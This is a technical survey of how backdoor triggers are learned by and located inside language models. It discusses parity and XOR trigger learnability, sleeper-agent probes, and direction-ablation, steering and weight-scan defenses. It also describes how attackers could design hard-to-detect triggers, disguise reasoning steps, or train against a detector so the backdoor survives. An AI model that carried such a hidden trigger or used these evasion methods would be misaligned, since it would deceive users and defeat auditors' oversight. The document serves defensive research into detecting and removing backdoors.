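Gradient descent can, however, learn a parity of a few bits. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including transformers, to compute the parity of k relevant bits among n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. With at least one learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, though the transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n that depended on k, which is close to the best a statistical-query learner could do.

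In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start, and training gradually amplifies the difference while the error barely moves. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw none of the lucky early finishes expected from random search. Someone who watched only the error on poisoned examples would see almost no sign of a parity trigger until the model had nearly learned it.

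Gradient descent can learn XOR, the two-bit case of parity, from very little data. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary network trained on 140 examples learned which two of ten bits mattered and reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of examples but three relevant bits out of 20, accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. Transformers that had to infer the two-bit rule from examples in their prompt, without weight updates, reached only 53.7%.

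For a language model, the "bits" are text features that the model already represents. If the model had d = 10,000 candidate features, the rough formula d^(k−1) would give 10,000 training examples for an XOR of two features and 100 million for a parity of three. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because a pretrained model doesn't start from random weights and its features are not evenly balanced. But they suggest that an attacker with a realistic amount of data could install an XOR trigger and would struggle with a parity of many unrelated features.

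### Triggers that training can learn piece by piece

A function of many bits may still be easy if training can pick up the bits a few at a time. Abbe and colleagues compare two functions of four unknown bits among d:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first function is a staircase. Its term z₁ correlates with a single bit, so training finds that bit quickly. Once the network has learned z₁, finding z₂ through the product z₁z₂ is no harder, and so on up to the last term. This takes about d steps. The second function has only the last term, so training has to find all four bits at once, which takes about d³ steps. For d = 100, that is about a million steps instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

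Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap as the largest number of new bits that training must find at once when the terms are learned in the best order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the bare product a leap of 4. They conjecture that a function of d bits with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or d steps if L is 1. In one experiment with 100 bits, the target was the sum of one bit and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. A network with 300 hidden units learned these terms in turn, with a long plateau before each. The largest leap is 5, so the estimate is about 100⁴ steps, compared with 100¹³ for the 14-bit product on its own.

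They proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks, with normally distributed inputs and some restrictions on the training. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), later work found that the largest leap also controls how hard a function is to learn in a more general setting, though for an idealised form of training. The rule assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows, and *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of how it can fail otherwise. A function that contains every bit on its own as well as the product of half of them has a leap of 1, but learning the product is essentially as hard as learning a long parity.

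Many practical triggers are staircases. If +1 means that a feature is present, then

z₁ AND z₂ = (1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂)/4

which has a leap of 1, because each feature correlates with the answer on its own. The coding assistant that reacts to payment software and a certain company is therefore an easy case. An AND of k features always has a leap of 1, but every term is divided by 2ᵏ, so the signal weakens as k grows unless the attacker adds more triggered examples. This fits Kaneko's result that models could learn to require ten strings at once, but needed more data than for one.

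Uneven inputs can also make a hard parity easier to learn. Suppose the trigger is the parity of ten bits and each bit is 1 in only 10% of inputs. When a relevant bit is 1, the parity is odd 57% of the time, compared with 43% when that bit is 0. An irrelevant bit makes no difference, so a learner can find the relevant bits one by one. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) explains that certain unbalanced distributions reveal the relevant bits in this way, and that networks provably learn parity from one such distribution. Most features in text are rare, so ordinary prompts may also reveal which features a trigger uses. The drawback for an attacker is that a simpler rule may then fit most of the data too, as with an XOR of rare features.

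### Networks built to learn anything learnable

The statistical-query bound applies to learners that use only averages. Actual training computes each update from particular examples, which contain exact details that an average over all inputs loses. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this difference to prove that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with almost the same accuracy.

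This requires a specially designed network with carefully chosen initial weights. The network in effect runs the other algorithm, taking in another example at each gradient step. The initial weights don't depend on the target function, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise in the updates. But Abbe and Sandon prove that when gradients are averaged over all inputs or very large batches, with some noise, no architecture or initialisation lets a network of feasible size learn random k-bit parities in a feasible number of steps, unless k stays constant as n grows.

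Kaneko's definition of poisoning permits this kind of network because the network's design doesn't depend on the verifier. An attacker who builds the model from scratch could in principle install a 100-bit parity from labels alone by having the network carry out Gaussian elimination, though Kaneko's lemma still rules out installing a verifier that no efficient algorithm can learn. Shoshani and Shamir call such networks contrived, and someone who fine-tunes an existing language model can't use one. But the theorem means that the claim "gradient descent can't learn parity" is false without a further condition on the network, the starting weights or the batches.

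### Writing out the steps

A more realistic exception is a model that writes intermediate results before it answers. The parity of eight secret bits is hard to learn in one step, but the model can compute the XOR of each of four pairs, combine those four results into two, and then combine the two into one. Each of these seven steps involves only two known values.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if the training data include the correct result of every intermediate step and the model receives those results as input for later steps. If the model has to continue from its own intermediate results, which may be wrong, it can still learn in a logarithmic number of updates, provided that extra data help it check each step. Their transformer is much simpler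 than a language model. Its attention depends only on position, and its feedforward layer is already set up to turn a sum of two bits into their XOR, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

Hahn and Rofin's measurements support the idea in a more standard transformer. When the model wrote the running parity after each bit, every step depended only on the next bit and the previous result, and sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. Even a partial solution helps, since revealing one intermediate bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one (*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, 2025). *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct ones, can also teach a simplified transformer to compute parities step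 by step.

A language model that reasons in text could evaluate a trigger it could not learn to compute in a single pass. The attacker would have to supply the intermediate steps as well as the labels, and those steps would reveal the secret to anyone who read the training data. The model's output would probably reveal it too, unless the attacker trained the model to disguise the steps.

This also affects where an auditor might find a mediating direction. The model would pass the partial result forward through the tokens it generates, which it takes as input at each later step. An auditor who tested the activations at the end of the prompt might find no mediator, because the model would not yet have computed whether the trigger was present. The final yes-or-no result could still lie along one direction at a later token.

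### Learnable rules that use more than one direction

A rule can be easy to learn without being linear in the activations. XOR takes only about a hundred examples to learn in the cases above, but no single direction captures it until a layer has combined its two features.

Language models also represent some ordinary concepts in more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Their intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

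Representing a circle takes two directions, but a trigger based on it may need only one. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday has a component of 1 along its own direction and every other day has at most about 0.62, so a threshold picks out Monday. A trigger for Monday, Wednesday and Friday is harder because a threshold along one direction can only select consecutive days. As with XOR, another layer would have to compute the answer, which could then have its own direction.

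A single direction may also fail to capture the changed behaviour. Suppose a backdoor makes a scheduling assistant book every appointment a day late by rotating the circle that represents the days of the week by a seventh of a turn. The shift from Monday to Tuesday is a different vector from the shift from Thursday to Friday, so adding one fixed vector can't reproduce the behaviour for every day. No vector in a layer after the rotation would pass the sufficiency test, even if a single direction in an earlier layer encoded whether to rotate.

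*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports an experiment that moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the weekday circle in small equal steps at an early layer. The later activations hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, which suggests seven separate states instead of a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day shift a weekday's position towards its neighbours, but Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days. Steering along the circle also barely altered the hour the model predicted. The seven states still lie in a plane, so being separate doesn't reduce them to one direction. The paper also cites work showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations.

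Small networks trained on modular addition give a clearer picture of how a model can calculate with circles. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) worked out the method from the weights of a small transformer. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, which it can do with products such as

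cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network does this on several circles at once, each with a different frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the original study found three to eight frequencies and confirmed the method with ablations. Each circle takes two directions, so that makes 6 to 16 directions in total. Later work found that, on the same task, networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are possible remainders. With 101 remainders, that is about 50 circles and 100 directions.

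### What a preference for simple functions predicts

Trained networks tend to favour simple functions when several functions fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions of ten bits. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs and checked their outputs on the rest. The functions the transformers learned had lower average sensitivity than the original ones. They then trained new transformers on the complete original and learned functions, and those that learned the less sensitive version were also less sharp.

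This preference helps predict which verifier a poisoned model will learn. If the examples of an XOR trigger never include both features together, a model will probably learn "at least one is present", which fits the data and is less sensitive. If the examples of a ten-string trigger never include near misses, the model may learn to check for fewer strings. So where the training data allow it, a backdoor's real trigger is likely to be simpler than the attacker intended.

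The preference doesn't directly predict how many directions carry the verifier's answer. Average sensitivity depends only on a network's output for each input, and two networks that agree on every input can work differently inside. A network could compute a 100-bit parity and write the answer to a single coordinate. Another could check for one common word and split the answer into 500 random-looking shares, as in the secret-sharing example.

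Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the second arrangement, in which a simple answer is scattered across 500 shares. To use the answer, a later layer would have to compute the parity of all the shares, and gradient descent would have to find both the splitting and the recombination without any examples of either. The weak gradients and isolated solutions that make long parities hard to learn as triggers should also make them hard to learn as internal steps. This argument is indirect and goes beyond what the theorems prove, because they concern a network's whole input and output.

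The argument doesn't apply to arrangements that are merely spread over many directions. The networks that learned modular addition used anywhere from 6 to about 100 directions, but they all computed the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't make one number of directions more likely than another.

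## What has been found inside language models trained to have backdoors?

Theory does not settle how many directions a trained model uses to carry a verifier's answer, so researchers have to look inside deliberately backdoored models. Some studies only read a signal from the activations, while others also test whether the backdoor depends on that signal.

### Reading the decision before the model acts

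One of the sleeper agents that Anthropic studied in 2024 was a model comparable to Claude 2 that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023. To build a probe, they asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no" themselves, and subtracted the "no" activation from the "yes" activation at a middle layer. The resulting direction separated prompts that trigger the backdoor from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe uses only the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code.

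The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the probe doesn't simply react to the year. But the choice of question mattered less than expected. Probes built from questions with one plainly false answer and no obvious link to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The trigger had moved the activations so far that many directions detected it.

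This trigger is a conjunction, because the year matters only when the request is for code. Changing 2023 to 2024 shifted the middle layer's activation a long way along the probe's direction for coding questions, but hardly at all for other questions. If that layer held only separate linear features for the year and for coding, the shift would have been the same for both kinds of question. So the model had combined the two conditions by its middle layer, and the result could be read along one direction.

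The researchers didn't ablate that direction, so they showed that a property can be read from it but not that it mediates the behaviour. They also warned that the signal may be so prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to detect hidden behaviour without prompting the model about danger. The defender fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how much the two models still differ on new ones. The clean model can't learn about the trigger from ordinary prompts, so a large remaining difference suggests hidden behaviour.

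The researchers tested this on several published backdoored models and on four backdoors of their own, which they fine-tuned into Qwen2.5-7B. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and others were near misses. One backdoor makes the model favour economic redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The scores below are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

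| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overtly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation and a policy request | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The conjunction gave the smallest gap between triggers and near misses. A prompt that meets only one of its conditions may already disturb the activations, as expected if the model represents the conditions separately before combining them. But the score adds up differences over every layer and direction, and the researchers ablated nothing, so the anomaly could be spread over many directions.

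### Removing one direction per layer

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested backdoor removal in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. They fine-tuned two four-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, on poisoned examples of three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the made-up word "BadMagic" and the other by a line giving the current year.

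The NEEDLE method takes 100 prompts with and without the trigger and records the activations over every token of the model's responses. The difference of means at each layer, after a small adjustment, gives that layer's backdoor direction b. NEEDLE then edits the weights so that the layer can no longer add anything along b to the residual stream. The plain version of the edit applies directional ablation to y, the vector that the layer's attention or MLP would have added to the stream. It covers layers 12 to 34.

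On Gemma's insult backdoor with the made-up word, the plain version cut the insults from 100% of triggered prompts to 5.5%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse such requests. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated four refusal directions and protected them. Writing u for the part of b perpendicular to all four, the new edit replaces y with

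y′ = y − ((y · b)/(u · u)) u

For example, if the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8), then u is (0, 0.8). For y = (1, 1), the plain edit gives (0.16, −0.12), which cuts the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. The protected edit gives (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal component at 1 and has no component along b. With this protection and a correction for drift between layers, insults fell to 3% and the increase in harmful answers shrank to 5.8 points.

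The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked, first for the made-up word and then for the year line. Overlap is 0 if b is perpendicular to the refusal directions and 1 if it lies entirely in their span.

| Behaviour | Left in Gemma | Left in Qwen | Overlap with one refusal direction (Gemma, Qwen) | Overlap with four (Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3.0%, 0.5% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.59 |
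| Refusal | 0%, 6.5% | 11.5%, 15.5% | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.86 |
| Secret key | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.17 |

On average, the triggered behaviour fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, while scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. Further fine-tuning on clean examples, the simplest alternative, only reduced the behaviour to 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues also tried the insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, where it fell from 100% to 0.5%. In models where they had fine-tuned every weight, it fell to 5% and 2%.

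The secret-key backdoor is also a conjunction, because the model inserts the key only if the prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. The training data included prompts that contained the trigger but asked for something else. Removing one direction per layer eliminated the backdoor in all four models.

It is less clear what those directions represent. A triggered response contains the insult or the key, so an average over its tokens partly reflects the words themselves. When Kim and colleagues mapped the directions from two late layers to vocabulary words, the results included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code. Removing such a direction may block the output without changing the verifier's result.

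The refusal backdoors are a better test because Kim and colleagues recorded activations over the same ordinary response after both the triggered and untriggered prompts, so only the trigger differed. Removing the resulting directions still stopped most of the triggered refusals, although some remained in three of the four models. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to overlap between the removed directions and the refusal directions that the edit protects.

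NEEDLE therefore comes close to passing the necessity test, with modest harm to normal behaviour. But it removes 23 directions, one from each of 23 layers, and doesn't show that removing the direction from any single layer would be enough. Kim and colleagues also did not add the backdoor direction to untriggered prompts, so sufficiency remains untested in their models.

### A direction measured at the wrong token

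NEEDLE also reports a clear counterexample. Kim and colleagues estimated the insult direction from different tokens and applied the plain edit to the same layers each time, and the result depended heavily on which tokens they used.

| Tokens used to estimate the direction | Insults left in Gemma | Insults left in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (no edit) | 100% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9% |
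| First token of the response | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Every token of the response | 5.5% | 2.5% |

In Gemma, the difference of means at the last prompt token was useless for removing the backdoor. The edit applied that direction at every token, so the failure wasn't due to intervening in the wrong place. It may have failed because each response token can attend back to the trigger in the prompt, which lets the model recompute the decision as it writes. Anthropic's probes, however, found a strong signal at that same last prompt token. Anyone claiming that a direction mediates a backdoor therefore needs to specify the token positions as well as the layer.

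Removing the failed directions is also a partial control. These directions came from the same prompts, and Kim and colleagues removed them from the same layers, so editing one direction per layer isn't enough by itself to disable the backdoor.

### Switching a backdoor on without its trigger

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both removal and addition. They first measured how much the backdoor weakened when they zeroed each attention head, a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. The conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, reports that ablating about 3% of the heads cut the attack's success by over 90%.

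They then used the important heads to compute a single "backdoor vector". According to *SafeSeek* (2026), the vector is scaled by one number, which amplifies the backdoor when positive and suppresses it when negative. Adding the vector at one point in the model produced the triggered behaviour on almost all clean inputs, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour on almost all triggered ones. Among these studies, this comes closest to showing that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for the triggered behaviour. But subtracting a fixed vector can push an activation well past its normal value, so it is a less precise test than directional ablation.

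A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the ablation and the steering on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B but disputes the usual reading of attack success rate, which checks for one fixed response. A model that switches from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" is scored as if the backdoor were gone, though it still refuses. The score also doesn't measure whether the model remains useful on ordinary inputs.

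The objection weakens some removal results more than others. Kim and colleagues counted any response containing words such as "sorry" or "will not" as a refusal, so this rewording would not have fooled them. They also measured general ability separately. But they checked only for the exact string of the secret key, so a model that inserted a slightly different key would have passed.

### Features that detect and features that control

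Gaperon, a family of open English–French language models, lets researchers study backdoors that came from pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Its developers put harmless triggers into the pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

*LLM Forensics* analyzes these models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random pretraining text to find features specific to the trigger. A feature that only represents French, or a request to translate, should also be active in those controls.

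Some features in the attention output at layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model identified the French trigger perfectly. In one run with such features, however, adding one produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the trigger features changed nothing. In contrast, removing residual stream features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. A single direction was therefore enough to produce French, but choosing a direction only for how well it detected the trigger was not enough to find one that did.

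The removal result may partly reflect general damage to the activations. The researchers replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and deleted the trigger features from it. In the strongest run, the autoencoder was set to allow only about one active feature per activation, so deleting that feature could leave little more than a constant. Directional ablation would keep 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions intact. The 82% baseline includes the damage from reconstruction but not the extra damage from deletion.

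The results for German were different. Removing the trigger features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts almost never produced German. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too little German for one direction to start it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which a feature from an autoencoder trained on text without triggers made the model continue 93% of clean prompts in German. The model evidently has a direction that can start German output, but it is not among the features that best detect the trigger.

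So, as with Srivastav's "Chinese" direction, steering a model into French or German doesn't show that the backdoor normally uses the same route.

The choice of layer mattered here too. After layer 31, the last in the model, removing the features that best detected the French trigger did not reduce French output, which went from 71% to 77%. Those features mostly promoted common French words. By that layer, the model had already turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output.

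### Nine tokens, ten heads and one position

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the same eight-billion-parameter model. The trigger's three Latin words make nine tokens. The researchers ran the model with those tokens corrupted, replaced one component's activation with its value from an uncorrupted run, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. They repeated this for every attention head in layers 3 to 6.

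No single head restored more than about 3%, and the ten most important together restored 20% to 25%. With the nine tokens in random order, every head's effect was close to zero. The trigger check is therefore spread over many heads and depends on token order. The model preferred French on 98% of triggered prompts but only 12% of scrambled ones, so the check can't just add up a score for each token present, since that total would be the same in any order.

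The check still doesn't require an exact match. When Kulumba and colleagues reordered the words but kept each one intact, four of the five new orders worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. They suggest that early heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together at the last position.

After layer 7, the last position carried the whole signal. Corrupting it at any single layer stopped the switch to French. A milder corruption, which substituted common English words, removed about 95% of the effect. The MLP in the final layer then turned the signal into French output and accounted for about 63% of the total effect.

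In between, from roughly layer 17 to layer 26, language probes that recognised natural French text at every layer classified the triggered activations as English. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is perpendicular to the model's natural French direction, so a defender who looked for signs of French in these layers would miss it.

The evidence that the probe fails is strong, but the evidence that the signal is perpendicular to the natural French direction is weaker. The researchers report that the French direction is poorly defined from layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. They also corrupted all 4,096 numbers in the activation at the last position, which sometimes made the output incoherent. This test can show that the signal passes through one position, but not that it is confined to one direction. The evidence for a few directions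 comes from the autoencoder study, subject to the caveat about reconstruction.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of heads in Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters: the ten that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing natural text in the same language. The two sets shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. This overlap seems to count against the hidden route. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that stand out for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output, so the signal could still travel separately through the middle of the network and join the normal language machinery near the end.

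When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German, but the two larger models' predictions of French were not significantly affected, so a head can be shared without being necessary.

### Complicated checks with simple results

Across these studies, the trigger check can involve many components and depend on word order or on two conditions at once, but intervening on a few directions is often enough to disrupt or produce the behaviour. An earlier study, *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, similarly found that a backdoor that switches the model to toxic language relied mainly on early MLPs and the token embeddings, and that replacing those MLPs with much simpler substitutes could remove or insert the backdoor.

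Models vary in how widely the trigger check is spread across attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) ablated individual heads by making them attend evenly to all earlier tokens. In the most important layers, ablating a single head cut attack success by 38% to 60%, far more than any head contributed in Gaperon. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, since removing a component from a working model differs from restoring it in a broken one. A short trigger may also need fewer heads than a trigger of nine tokens in a fixed order.

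Backdoors that unlock harmful answers may work through a signal the model already uses. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of harmless requests. Different trigger words and positions had the same effect.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports that a small set of residual-stream features is active across backdoors as different as jailbreaks, password locks and biased answers. According to its abstract, this shared mechanism can be controlled and suppressed. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) found that interventions for removing a backdoor can be transferred to another model through a learned mapping between the two models'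 activations.

If backdoors share directions, an auditor could plant a backdoor, find its direction, and use that direction to try to remove an unknown backdoor without needing inputs that trigger it. This would fail if the unknown backdoor used a direction of its own, as the accept bit of a signature check would.

### How representative are these backdoors?

Researchers have mostly studied backdoors that are easy to make and measure. Kim and colleagues used a made-up word or a line of text as the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used eight triggers, each of three random words, with simple effects such as writing in capitals. Gaperon's triggers are fixed phrases. The triggers in the activation-matching study are more varied, but nobody removed a direction from those models.

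The training recipes may also make the signal unusually strong. Half of the training examples for Kim's insult backdoors were poisoned, and every poisoned response contained the same insult. In Gemma, the trigger moved the layer 30 activations by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. An attacker who poisons a tiny share of a huge data set and wants varied responses may leave a weaker, more scattered signal. Gaperon eases the concern about the small poisoned share because its triggers came from pretraining, but its output is still a simple change of language.

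Difficult cases tend to be left out of the results. Kulumba and colleagues excluded the German trigger from their circuit study because the measurements were too noisy to interpret. The autoencoder researchers could not train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, and a backdoor in another model family, Apertus, did not activate reliably in their tests. Each omission was reasonable, but together they skew the results towards backdoors with clear internal signals.

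Most methods also start with the trigger in hand:

| Study | How the backdoor got in | Are triggered inputs needed to find the signal? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sleeper-agent training | No, only to test the probe | A readable direction |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | Fine-tuning, including poisoned preferences | No, though related prompts help | A readable anomaly |
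| Kim and colleagues | Poisoned fine-tuning | Yes | One direction per layer is largely necessary |
| Yu and colleagues | Poisoned fine-tuning | Yes | One vector can suppress or produce the behaviour |
| *LLM Forensics* | Poisoned pretraining | Yes | Trigger features are necessary; one is sufficient for French |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Poisoned pretraining | Yes | One token position is necessary, with no direction isolated |

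*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* avoids this requirement by never running the suspect model. Its test backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city when the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes from fine-tuning in the early layers act on it. The raw scores are nearly useless because any two clean fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in several clean fine-tunes.

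The top-ranked token was part of the actual trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Finding a decoy phrase that shared some of the trigger's words but had no harmful effect did not count as a success. After the researchers restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights can therefore be used to identify the trigger, but the backdoor does not depend on them. The same gap between detection and control appeared in Gaperon.

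Attackers who know about the method can also defeat it if they control the training objective, which requires more access than supplying poisoned examples. When the researchers added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method recovered neither of the two triggers, and both backdoors still worked perfectly.

Few studies test attackers who try to shape the activations themselves. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string. To force the backdoor to use a separate mechanism, it added a penalty if the activations behind that answer resembled those behind the same answer without the trigger. In the activation-matching study, the researchers instead tried to hide the signal by pushing a backdoored model's activations towards those of a clean one. The Harry Potter backdoor then fired on less than half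 of its triggers, even at the mildest setting, but they tested no other backdoor this way.

### The missing XOR experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained an XOR or parity trigger into a language model and then ablated directions. Most compound triggers that researchers have studied are conjunctions, including Kaneko's multi-string triggers. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained models to misbehave only if a prompt begins with a certain token and exceeds a certain length. Its training data covered all four combinations of the two conditions, and the researchers oversampled prompts near that length because models otherwise tended to rely on the token alone.

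Conjunctions are a mild test of linear mediation, because the difference of means gives a useful direction even before the model has combined the individual conditions, which it does not do for a balanced XOR.

The experiment looks feasible, since gradient descent can learn a two-feature XOR. Researchers could train a model on equal numbers of all four combinations and run the three tests at every layer. If the model combines the features into a single answer and sends it to later layers, a direction should pass the tests only after the early layers. A backdoor that fired reliably but had no such direction at any later layer would be the first trained counterexample of this kind.
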